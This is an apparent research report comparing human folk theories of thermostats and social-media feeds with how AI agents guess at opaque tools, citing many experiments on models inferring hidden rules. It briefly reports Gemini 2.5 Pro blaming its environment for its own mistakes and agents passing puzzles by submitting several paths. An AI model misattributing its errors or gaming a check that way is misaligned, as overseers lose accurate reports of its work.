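# AI agents' folk theories about opaque tools and APIs

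## What a folk theory is, and why agents need guesses about their tools

A folk theory is an informal set of beliefs, built from experience and hearsay, that someone uses to explain and predict how a system behaves. People have folk theories about heating systems, phone batteries and the order of posts on social media. Researchers in human-computer interaction use the term mostly for people's explanations of algorithms they cannot inspect, such as the one behind Facebook's news feed.

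AI agents face a similar problem. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading what they return. A tool can be a search engine, a code executor, a file command or any other service the agent reaches through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The agent rarely sees how a tool works inside. It usually has only the tool's name, a short description and the results of earlier calls, so it has to guess the rest.

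### Kempton's thermostats

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton studied how Americans understand their thermostats. He called their ideas "folk" because a social group shares them and picks them up from daily life or other people, whereas specialists take their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments. He called them "theory" because they use abstractions that carry over to similar situations, yield predictions and guide behaviour.

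Kempton found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer, not harder. In the valve theory, the dial controls the flow of heat, as a tap controls water, and a higher setting heats the house faster. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a gas pedal. He thought the house stayed at an even temperature because he had found a setting at which the heat coming in matched the heat leaking out.

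Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right and the valve theory as wrong. Of the 12 Michigan residents Kempton interviewed in detail, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three gave part of it. Using these interviews, a Welsh survey and some unpublished data on students, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, though this is a rough figure from small samples.

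The valve theory still produces habits that work. People who hold it turn up the heat when the weather gets colder, and in many houses that is right, because the outlying rooms do cool down. They also expect higher settings to burn more fuel, which is true, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. They therefore have a reason to turn the dial down at night. One woman told Kempton that her husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that reheating the house would use up whatever the cooler night had saved. He was right that the thermostat works as a switch, but without a theory of heat loss he missed that a cooler house loses less heat.

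The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism, and people who hold it adjust the dial more than they need to and waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes on design, is harsher about it than Kempton. He calls it an "erroneous folk theory" in *The Psychology of Everyday Actions*, a chapter of his 2013 book *The Design of Everyday Things*, because the maximum setting cannot bring a room to the desired temperature any sooner and makes the room overshoot. Kempton accepts that the furnace runs no faster, but argues that someone who comes in from the cold still feels chilled when the air reaches its normal temperature, so a short overshoot is more comfortable. He supports this with a thought experiment and concedes that a full analysis would need numbers. His case that the valve theory is useful is plausible, but he did not measure its effects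 on fuel bills or comfort.

Two further findings matter for agents. First, the theory was hard to correct. During the interview Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old way. Second, a theory is hard to infer from behaviour. Kempton had two years of automatic recordings from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one of the two homes he examined closely, somebody adjusted the thermostat at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake. He took this as the valve theory in action, but he had not interviewed the household, and he admitted that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record.

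### What a system shows of itself

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) explains how sensible people can form the wrong theory of such a simple device. The designer has a conception of the system, which Norman calls the design model. The user builds a mental model, an internal picture used to explain and predict what the system does. But the user can't see the design model and must work from the "system image", which is everything the system presents, including knobs, displays, manuals, help text and error messages. If the system image is poor, the user fills in the gaps. "Human beings are explanation machines", Norman writes in *Design as Communication*, and without enough information their explanations are likely to be wrong.

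Mental models are also messy. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman watched experienced people do sums on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, and one explained that sometimes a press "doesn't register". Norman thought the habit was fairly sensible, since it took almost no effort and spared people from remembering which machine had which rule. Uncertainty about what CLEAR did also made one person reluctant to press it in the middle of a problem, for fear of erasing too much.

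"Mental model" and "folk theory" overlap, and researchers do not always separate them. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) treats a mental model as a functional blueprint of a system and a folk theory as a looser set of guiding beliefs about the whole. It counts a folk theory as "good enough" if it helps its holder reach a goal, whether or not anyone could prove it correct. That standard suits thermostats, where a mistake wastes some fuel, much better than tools where a mistake deletes a database.

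### What happens in a tool call

For an agent, the system image is usually text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives the simple example of a question that requires the current weather in Vienna. The exchange runs as follows.

1. The application that hosts the model puts the user's request into the model's context, the text from which the model works, along with the name, description and inputs of each available tool.
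2. The model writes a structured call. It names the function `get_weather` and gives "Vienna" as the location.
3. The application runs the function. The model has only written a request, and a separate program carries it out.
4. The application adds the return to the context. The model continues from the longer text, and either calls another tool or answers.

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, put the same loop into symbols. Each tool has four parts, $t_i = \{n_i, d_i, p_i, e_i\}$: a name, documentation, parameters and the executable function. Given a user's query $q$, the model $M$ draws its next stretch of text $s$ from

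$$s \sim P_M(s \mid q, (n_1, d_1, p_1), \dots, (n_n, d_n, p_n)).$$

The function $e_i$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the model's output depends on the text written about the tool, and the tool's code affects the output only through its results. The system computes $r_i = e_i(\text{args}_i)$ and appends $r_i$ to the context before the model continues. The model has to fill in whatever the text and the results leave out, either from its training or by guessing.

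Many applications now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an application offers tools, resources and prompts to a model (*tok*, 2026). This common format makes tools easier to connect but doesn't ensure that their descriptions are accurate.

Besides lacking the source code, an agent may not know the stored state, such as what earlier calls or other users have left in a database. It may not know its permissions, such as whether its password lets it empty a folder or only read it. The description may not specify a command's scope, meaning which machine, directory or account it acts on. The agent may also not know a call's side effects, which are the changes it makes beyond the value it returns, as when a "save" function also emails everyone on a project.

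A good tool description can cover much of this. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) says a description should tell the model about side effects and error handling, among other things. It also lists "unclear mutation boundaries", meaning doubt about which data a tool may change, as a fault that can lead agents to call the wrong tool or misread a result.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a test in which Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick had to create some directories and files. It succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. In the failed run, it used a general Python tool instead of the file commands. Its code ran without a syntax error, but the base directory did not appear. To find the cause, the model called `get_cwd`, a tool that returns the current working directory, and received the directory of the server that ran the agent. It kept working in the wrong place until it had used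 up its 20 rounds. The paper calls this "environment confusion". One can equally call it a wrong guess about the tool's scope, since the model treated the server's directory, which the tool had reported accurately, as the one it needed for the task.

### Two kinds of opacity

A tool is opaque when its users cannot tell how it behaves from what they can see. Hallinan and colleagues, whose benchmark tests agents on such tools, distinguish two sources of opacity.

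With documentation opacity, the tool behaves predictably and somebody could describe it, but the description is missing or wrong. For example, an office's room-booking function might take a number labelled `length`. Long-time staff all know that it counts half-hours, but nobody has written this down. An agent that enters 60 for a one-hour meeting books the room for 30 hours. A sentence in the description stating the unit would prevent this mistake.

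A tool is intrinsically opaque when its behaviour is too complex to write down. A web search engine takes only a line of text, but no manual can explain how it will rank pages for every query, and even its makers cannot predict every case. Better documentation helps only up to a point, and the agent has to learn the rest by trying queries and looking at the results. Norman described a related difficulty in 1986, when he wrote that a single coherent model was fairly easy to design for a spreadsheet but perhaps impossible for a general-purpose operating system.

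### Guesses, inventions and beliefs

A guess about a tool is a single untested belief on which an agent acts, and it may well be right. For example, an agent might assume that the weather function returns temperatures in Celsius when the description doesn't give the unit. If the assumption is wrong, the answer can be wrong even though the call passes every check on its form. Such a guess differs from inventing a tool or getting a fact about the world wrong. If the agent calls `get_pollen_count` and no such function exists, it has invented a tool, and the application can detect this by checking the name against its list. If it writes that Vienna is the capital of Hungary, it has a fact about the world wrong, which a reader can check in an atlas.

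Research on "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident fabrications, often groups these errors together. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) class the choice of non-existent or irrelevant tools as one type of error and incorrect, omitted or fabricated inputs as another. They separate both from false claims about the world. They describe a mistaken picture of what a tool does as a cause of such errors, often resulting from poor documentation. The boundary is not sharp, since an agent may fill in a wrong input because it has misunderstood what the input means.

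In this report, an agent believes that a function returns Celsius if it is disposed to act and write accordingly. It converts the figures on that basis, states the unit if asked, and perhaps mentions it in its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working. The definition makes no claim about inner experience. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for a similar purpose.

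These signs can disagree, and some deserve more trust than others. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence, so what an agent does with a tool should normally count for more than its later explanation. But defining an agent's beliefs by its behaviour can miss information the model has encoded. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity indicates that a task needs a tool. The experimenters made each of six models attempt tasks without tools and labelled the tasks it failed as tool-necessary. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to write. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the models often failed to act on this information. The experiment concerned the need for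 a tool, not beliefs about how one works.

A guess becomes more like a folk theory when the agent keeps it and applies it to new cases, which is easier for agents that save notes between sessions. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) warns that a false pattern in such memory can outlast the conversation that produced it, and that the agent's actions based on it then shape the evidence the agent sees next. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents with 30 hours of notes played a game worse than agents with none. The researchers hypothesize that false beliefs in the notes caused this. One agent had written that towers must be thrown rather than placed.

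Nobody in that study calls the note a folk theory. A brief search of preprints and the open web found no work that applies the term to agents' beliefs about their tools, though it could have missed an isolated use. In AI research, the phrase usually refers to people's ideas about AI models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses it for slogans that come to be treated as general accounts of what such systems are, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) applies it to users' explanations of manipulative chatbots.

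Applying the term "folk theory" to agents is therefore an analogy, and its weak point is the word "folk". Kempton meant beliefs that a group shares, but the false beliefs in the game differed from one agent to the next, which makes them more like Norman's mental models. Agents that run on the same model do share their training, though, so they might make the same wrong guess about a tool without communicating.

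## People and the Facebook News Feed

Some of the most detailed research on folk theories concerns the News Feed, which Facebook launched in 2006. An algorithm selects which posts from friends and followed pages each user sees. By the mid-2010s it drew on close to 100,000 factors, and Facebook did not explain exactly how it used them. Users saw the selected posts and had to guess how the algorithm chose them.

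### Blaming friends for a filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*. They set quotas for age, gender, race and social class to make the sample roughly resemble the US population, but it wasn't random. The sessions ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space, so the results describe Facebook users of more than a decade ago.

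To find out who knew about the algorithm without revealing that it existed, the researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it would, and believed they could find everything their friends posted if they scrolled far enough. The other 15 knew that Facebook left some posts out.

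The 25 had noticed that they missed posts, and they blamed themselves for scrolling too quickly or not visiting often enough, or thought their friends were the reason. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. One participant knew that a friend had family troubles and supposed that the friend had deactivated her account. The participant whose remark became the paper's title had never seen a post from one of her friends, and took this as a sign that they weren't close. The friend had been posting, but Facebook had probably filtered the posts out. Jezebel's *Many, many Facebook users still don't know* quotes the researchers on the extreme case, in which a developer adjusts a parameter and "someone somewhere wrongly starts to believe themselves to be unloved".

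These participants had no theory of the algorithm because they did not know it existed, so they explained its effects by the causes they did know about. An agent could easily do the same. If a customer-search function silently omits closed accounts, an agent that gets an empty result may report that the customer never existed. Agents can also make the opposite error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent in the AI Village experiment, blamed its environment for what were often its own mistakes.

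### How some users found out

Twelve of the 15 participants who knew the feed was filtered had worked it out by comparing what they saw from different friends. One had about 900 friends and felt that only 30 of them ever appeared. Seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much material for the feed to show all of it. Only three had heard about the algorithm from other people or the news.

The aware participants also opened Facebook more often, 27 times a day on average against about seven for the others. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, and all six who had never adjusted their feed settings were unaware. Years of membership, number of friends and the share of posts that Facebook hid made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people who get no outside information have to engage actively to learn that the algorithm exists, and that seeing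 its output is not enough.

This is plausible, but people may instead have looked for the settings because they already knew about the filter. The page managers are better evidence because it is clear how they could have learned about it. Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Several noticed that some posts reached far more people than others, and the researchers think they applied the same idea to their personal feeds.

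### A display of what Facebook left out

The researchers then showed all the participants the posts missing from their feeds. Their program, FeedVis, displayed two columns side by side, one with every story the participant's friends had posted over a period of up to a week and the other with only those that had appeared in the News Feed. Stories in both columns had a blue background, and hidden stories had a white one. A second view sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared in the feed, from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown". In two further views, participants could move friends and posts between categories to build the feed they would have preferred.

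Many participants were shocked by the length of the first column, and some were angry, especially when the missing posts came from family or close friends. One compared it to waking up in *The Matrix*. The anger often faded as they read on, since many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges among their friends that did not concern them. By the end, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter. On average, they moved 43% of their friends but only 17% of the posts to a different category.

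Thirty participants answered an e-mail two to six months later. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 said they had started trying to influence what Facebook showed. Thirteen had begun to use the feed's settings, mostly to switch from "Top Stories" to "Most Recent". Ten had changed how they treated their friends' posts. Some liked fewer posts because a like might have consequences later, while others liked more to keep a friend in their feed.

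Switching to "Most Recent" reorders the feed at once, so a user can see whether it worked. Withholding a like has no visible result, so a person can do it for months without learning whether it has any effect. The researchers asked people what they had changed but did not measure whether anyone's feed changed in response.

### Ten theories, none of them confirmed

Participants thought aloud about what the algorithm might be doing while they looked at FeedVis. The 2015 paper left these ideas for later work. The follow-up, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), sorted them into ten folk theories. The researchers drew the theories from interviews before, during and after participants viewed the display. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes all ten.

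| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. |
| Control Panel | Hiding posts and changing settings affects what appears. |
| Global Popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people. |
| Format | Text, photos and videos reach different numbers of people. |
| Original Content | A photo you upload yourself spreads further than one you reshare. |
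| Narcissus | You see more from people who are like you or belong to the same groups. |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | Someone who posts constantly can fill the feed and bury other people's posts. |
| Fresh Blood | New friends appear more often. |
| Randomness | Facebook picks a share of each friend's posts at random. |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook perceives everything about you, and nobody can know how it works. |

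Nobody showed that any of these theories was true. The researchers could see which posts went in and which came out, but they did not have Facebook's rules. The theories also can't all be right as they stand, since a feed that picks posts at random does not also favour close friends. People may even have held opposite versions of the same theory. A user quoted by Quartz was sure that plain text reached more people than a post with a photo, but Joho the Blog's live notes (2017) on a talk by Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, list photos among the things people thought reached more users. The blogger warns that the notes are unreliable, so the photo example may be a mistake.

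At the end of the session, the researchers set tasks, such as getting a cousin's story to appear in the feed, and asked participants how they would do them. The plans drew on only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Eight people could think of nothing to try. One said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" Karahalios said in the talk that participants used these two theories because they let people do something. Someone who believes in Randomness or the Eye of Providence has nothing to try. People may therefore act on a theory because it suggests an action, whether or not they have better evidence for it than for the others.

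The paper calls FeedVis a display with "seams", or visible hints of how an automated system operates. Most software hides its seams so that people can use it without thinking about how it works. FeedVis did not reveal Facebook's rules, but it did show what the filter had removed. With this help, users developed theories quickly. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), which reviews the study, adds that they could produce several theories and compare them more easily. But all 40 participants saw the display while an interviewer questioned them, so the study cannot separate the effect of the seams from the effect of being asked.

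In her later dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019), Motahhare Eslami tested different levels of explanation for an algorithm that filters online reviews. Fuller explanations helped people understand how the algorithm reached a decision but did not change whether they agreed with it. The 2018 review also mentions an experiment in which people given placebo controls, which did nothing, felt more satisfied with their feeds. So the greater sense of control that participants reported after using FeedVis is weak evidence that they had understood the algorithm.

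A tool can have seams too. A search function might return "20 of 340 matches; archived records excluded" instead of a bare list of 20. The agent still wouldn't know how the function ranks its results, but it would know that there were more matches.

### Where the theories come from, and how they change

The Facebook participants were explaining a system they used every day, but people also theorise about systems that do not exist. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one sorted by an algorithm for relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) analysed 102,827 of their tweets in *Algorithms ruin everything*. People classified about 10,000 by hand, and the researchers used these to train a program to classify the rest.

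Between a fifth and a quarter of the tweets contained a folk theory. In most of these, which the researchers call abstract, people said that the algorithm would somehow spoil the timeline or turn Twitter into Facebook. A minority, 31% of the theories in the hand-classified tweets, were operational, meaning that people named something the algorithm would select for, such as popularity, relevance to the user or Twitter's own interests. People with operational theories tended to make more specific complaints, for example that they would no longer be able to follow live events. The researchers suggest that the theories frame the reactions, but the data show only that the two are correlated. Tweets also leave little room to explain a mechanism.

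The study counts opinions about an algorithm's likely consequences as folk theories, even when they don't explain how it works. "Algorithms ruin everything" would hardly meet Kempton's standard, which requires a theory to yield predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton's narrower definition is more useful for agents because it concerns what an agent expects a particular call to do.

In their 2018 interviews, DeVito and colleagues asked 28 people aged 19 to 25 how they thought Facebook, Instagram or Twitter decided who would see their posts, and where those ideas came from. Participants arranged cards with possible factors in order of importance, then received more cards and could revise the order. When participants asked whether they were right, the interviewers said they did not know.

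Twenty-five of the 28 participants drew on the platform itself. They noticed patterns, including things that were missing. An exchange student from Singapore ruled out location as a factor on Instagram because posts from friends in the United States did not come first. Some inferred the platform's priorities from its buttons. One participant reasoned that content must count in the ranking because Facebook let users reject a certain kind of content. Others started from the company's presumed interests and concluded that celebrities come first because they bring in money.

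Half the participants combined such observations with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. Outside confirmation was sometimes weaker than it looked. One participant had long suspected that likes and comments shaped the feed and became convinced when a boyfriend said so, but the boyfriend had got the idea from a Reddit post.

The researchers judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable and eight rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer challenged it. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations and made little use of what others told them. The study could not determine whether they were wrong more often, but this pattern suggests that experience with a system can make people confident without making them more eager to test their beliefs.

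A theory that works can also stop working when the platform changes. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks, using written prompts and follow-up interviews. The stakes for this group can be high. DeVito imagines a closeted woman who chooses tags and keywords to keep certain posts away from her family. Her method works for a month, until Facebook changes something without telling her. She has to notice the change before she can revise her theory. In the study, how people adapted depended on how sophisticated their theorising was and on their relationship with the platform. DeVito also cites evidence that people have become more aware of algorithms since the early Facebook studies, so the 62.5% figure should not be applied to users today.

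### How far the comparison with agents holds

Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found from focus groups in *Into the black box* that people also form folk theories about chatbots, but these are human beliefs about a model, not a model's beliefs about its tools. None of the Facebook or Twitter studies covered agents, so what follows is an argument from how agents work.

Agents have rough counterparts to both human sources of information. Tool returns correspond to what a user sees in the feed, and a model's training on documentation and forum discussions corresponds to hearsay. Agents can also draw inferences from a tool's options, much as users did from Facebook's buttons. An agent that finds an option called `include_archived` can reasonably conclude that the tool normally leaves archived records out. But an agent usually has a tool description too, while Facebook users had nothing so direct about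 how the feed ranked posts. An accurate description spares the agent much of the guessing, but a wrong one gives it a false theory. Second opinions are probably less useful to an agent than to a person, because another agent running on the same model may well share its wrong guess, and then their agreement adds little evidence.

People and agents differ more in their motives. The people in DeVito's studies cared what others thought of them, and this affected how carefully they checked. In the 2018 interviews, the few who compared sources before acting on them all wanted to present a polished image. The participant who thought a friend had kept her at a distance was interpreting a missing post in terms of their relationship. An agent normally has a task set by someone else, and how much it checks will depend on its training and instructions, so we can learn little about agents from the findings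 on reputation and hurt feelings. Agents may, however, share the habit of settling for a theory that is good enough for the task. If an agent's first call appears to succeed, it has no reason within the task to check whether the tool also did something else.

Human theories build up over years, and some of the 2018 participants had grown up with Facebook. Many agents keep nothing between sessions, so they don't develop the rigid theories some people had, but they tend to repeat earlier mistakes. Within a session, agents have an advantage over people because the exact text of earlier calls and returns usually remains in their context. Agents that keep notes are closer to people, but those notes can contain false rules, as they did for the game-playing agents. Training creates another problem, similar to DeVito's case of the changed platform. If a company changes an API after a model's training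 ends, the model still has the old theory and may get no sign that it is out of date.

Agents should be able to run more trials than Facebook users. A Facebook user can look at the feed 27 times a day and learn little, because friends, posts and possibly the algorithm change between looks. An agent can often call a function ten times in a minute and change a single input each time. This is the most useful form of active engagement, if the agent thinks to do it. However, cost and time limit the number of trials, and some actions, such as running a delete command on a live database, allow only one.

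The largest difference is whether anyone can check the theory. The most a Facebook user could do was visit a friend's page to see which posts hadn't reached the feed, as a few of the aware participants had done. An agent can make the same kind of check by listing a directory after creating a file. Researchers studying agents can check much more, because they can write the tool or read its code and mark each guess right or wrong. But with intrinsically opaque tools such as web search engines, both the agent and the researchers can check roughly as much as the Facebook users could.

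## Experiments in which models infer a hidden rule

Several research groups have built hidden mechanisms, let language models work out how they behave, and recorded which tests led to each guess. The mechanisms are toy machines, short programs and games, and the researchers speak of hypotheses rather than folk theories. But the models have much the same problem as an agent using an undocumented tool.

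### A machine that needs two objects

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns a test from child psychology into a text game. A room contains some objects and a machine with a light. Some of the objects are "blickets", a made-up word for things that can switch the machine on. The model can put an object on the machine, take one off, look around or leave. One blicket is enough to turn on the light under the "either" rule, while the "both" rule requires two together. Afterwards the researchers ask the model whether each object is a blicket.

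Suppose the light comes on when objects A and B are both on the machine. Four explanations fit.

| Explanation | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | on | off | on |
| Only B matters | off | on | on |
| Either is enough | on | on | on |
| The light needs both | off | off | on |

If a light comes on when A and B are tried together, there are four possible explanations: only A works, only B works, either works, or both are needed. Trying the pair again can't distinguish them, because the light would come on in all four cases. Trying A alone separates "either" from "both", and then trying B alone identifies the correct explanation. An agent has the same problem when it fills in two optional fields of an undocumented function and the call succeeds.

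GX-Chen and colleagues print the log of one agent that had three objects, numbered 0 to 2, and a machine whose light came on only when objects 1 and 2 were both on it. The agent added the objects one at a time, and the light came on when it added object 2, the last one. It took object 0 off and the light stayed on. At that point the log fitted a simple but wrong theory, that object 2 alone turns on the light. The agent then took object 1 off and the light went out, which ruled out this theory.

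One can count what each move achieved. If one, two or all three objects may matter, and the rule may be "any of them" or "all of them", there are 11 possible mechanisms. The first five moves reduced these to 7, 4, 4, 2 and 1. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measure the information from a test as

$$\log_2 \frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t},$$

where $N_{t-1}$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of hypotheses left before and after it. By this measure the third move, which first switched the light on, gave no information at all, and the fifth gave one bit. The agent then made five more moves, none of which could have changed the answer.

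Unlike this agent, many did not find the right test. GX-Chen and colleagues found that, across model families, sizes and prompt styles, models reliably inferred "either" rules but struggled with "both" rules. Performance fell further as the researchers added objects.

The researchers also gave models a fixed record to interpret, taken from earlier studies of people. Object A alone never lit the machine, A and C together did, and nobody tried C alone. If the machine needs two objects, A is a blicket, and if one is enough, it isn't. The models' answers were more like those of adults, who tend to assume that one object is enough, than those of children, who more readily accept that both are needed. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models learned this assumption from human writing. The resemblance is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Rules that require two objects also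 take more tests to identify, so some of the failures during free exploration may be due to the problem being harder.

Samiei and colleagues repeated the task with newer models, four objects and a new made-up word. They counted a run as successful if the model identified both the rule and the exact pair of objects.

| Who chose the tests | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
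| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on both rules. The paper stresses that models scored below the "top" humans, but it defines these as participants with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. The bias towards "either" was therefore almost gone in the strongest model tested but still large in the others, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

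GX-Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. The model first lists many different hypotheses, and the program discards duplicates. Each of the $t$ remaining hypotheses gets the same weight, $1/t$, no matter how natural or odd the model would rate it. The researchers then tell the model to choose actions that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and repeat the process after each result. With enough hypotheses at the start, models did as well on "both" as on "either" in a version with eight objects. However, the method can find the right rule only if the model lists it, and a real tool may behave in ways that nobody would think to list.

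### Watching compared with choosing the tests

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared models that only watch with models that choose their own tests. They mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and three kinds of black box:

- a program that turns a list of whole numbers into a single number
- a "language" that allows only certain strings of letters, such as some As followed by equally many Bs
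- an equation, $U = (\sum_i a_i x_i^r)^{1/r}$, for how much someone values a basket of goods, where the model sees which of two baskets is worth more and has to infer the weights $a_i$ and the exponent $r$.

In the watching condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples. Its scores stopped improving at about 10 examples. A Bayesian program, which keeps a probability for every candidate rule and updates it with each example, kept improving. The later examples therefore contained information that GPT-4o failed to use.

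In the other condition, GPT-4o started with 10 examples and then made as many as 50 queries of its own. Its scores rose for all three kinds of box. In one run, the hidden rule required a number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first supposed that the numbers of As and Bs could vary. The box rejected ABBBCCCC and ABCCCC but accepted AABBCCCC, and GPT-4o inferred the correct rule. It then tried a string of a new length, ABCC, which the box also accepted.

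To test whether the improvement came from better data or from the act of testing, Geng and colleagues showed GPT-4o the queries and answers from an earlier active session as ready-made examples. It did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, also gained little from GPT-4o's data and more from its own tests. The researchers conclude that choosing tests helps partly because a model can aim them at its current hypothesis.

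The comparison has a weakness because the ready-made examples came without the analysis GPT-4o had written between queries. GPT-4o scored 50.8 on programs and 34.7 on languages when it analysed the data freely before choosing queries, but 43.4 and 24.1 when it chose them without reasoning first. Making it write its hypothesis as Python code cut the program score to 19.2. So some of the benefit probably comes from the analysis between queries rather than from choosing the queries.

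Samiei and colleagues' results in people are consistent with Geng and colleagues' conclusion. One group of adults proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. With a "both" rule, only 12% of this group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who just watched and 69% of those who saw the results of their own tests. Samiei and colleagues made this comparison only in people, but the two studies together give some reason to doubt that one agent can learn a tool well from another agent's log of calls.

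Geng and colleagues also had people classify 20 failures from the watching condition for each kind of box. With programs, 17 were "overcomplication", in which the model read too much into the data and produced an elaborate rule. With equations, 16 were "overlooking", in which it ignored evidence or settled for a vague conclusion. With languages, 8 were overcomplication and 11 were overlooking. Overcomplication more closely resembles a folk theory, since the model attributes mechanisms to the box that the box doesn't have. Choosing tests helped less as the programs became harder, but more as the equations became harder.

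### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Newer models still have trouble finding rules when they can't run code. *Witness* (Ning, Liu et al., September 2026) tested 18 models on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules make some paths invalid, and the game highlights the offending squares after a failed attempt. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels in games that the researchers keep private.

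A model could fail because it had not found the rule or because it could not use it. To separate the two, Ning and colleagues put the true rules of eight other games into the prompt. Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 59.9 to 97.8 on a score that compares the number of actions with a human player's, and it solved every level in the test. General advice of the same length about observing and testing hypotheses raised it only to 63.6. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, went from 8.0 to 10.1 with the rules and 9.1 with the advice. Not knowing the rules explained nearly all of Opus 5's difficulty, but the smaller model could do little with the rules even when it was given them, so one shouldn't expect good documentation to help every agent equally.

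The software around the model also has a large effect on its score. With Prime-Agent, a system that lets a model write and run code, Opus 5 went from 30.6 to 68.1 on the private games. Part of the gain came from programs that submitted several paths, of which the game accepted only the valid one. When the researchers excluded levels on which code had tried three or more paths in one turn, the score was 55.3. An agent can get through a puzzle this way without a theory of the rule if wrong attempts carry no penalty.

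A model may also form a theory and not test it. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, November 2026) studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without rules or stated goals. In one game, stepping on a white plus turns a key, and the goal opens when the key matches it. The model stepped on the plus, concluded that it had collected the plus, and walked to the goal, which opened. Both the mistaken account and the true one predicted this, so the success did not expose the mistake, which the model corrected several calls later. The player turned the key again before entering the goal in 9 of 18 human recordings and in one of four comparable plays by the model. The people may have had other reasons for going back, but the extra step gave them another look at what the plus does.

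Telling the model to check didn't solve the problem. Aioanei and colleagues went back to points where a play had gone wrong and sampled new replies. At one point, 7 or 8 of 16 replies without advice took the same next step as a successful play. With advice to check, 3 did, and with a computed note containing the fact the model had missed, 15 did. Yet a package built around such notes didn't detectably improve results over whole games. Training the model to check more often lowered the number of new levels it completed in the same time, since checks use up time and computation. Of 40 attempts restarted from failed plays, 19 succeeded without any help. An agent that succeeds after someone improves a tool description or an error message might therefore well have succeeded without the change.

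*Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures more directly how models choose tests. A model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns, and the researchers compare how many tests fit its current guess with how many conflict with it. Ning and colleagues used this measure after training Qwen3.8-27B on their hidden-rule puzzles. The share of conflicting tests rose by 6.1 percentage points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The trained model also gained an average of 4.1 points across four outside benchmarks of discovery, so some of what it learned carried over.

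### What a model encodes, says and does

A model may work out a hidden fact but neither report it nor act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies this in three games: a repeated game with two actions, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player secretly doesn't know a word the others share. The hidden facts concern other players rather than tools, but in the simplest game the opponent picks A or B with fixed, unknown probabilities, much like a tool with erratic output.

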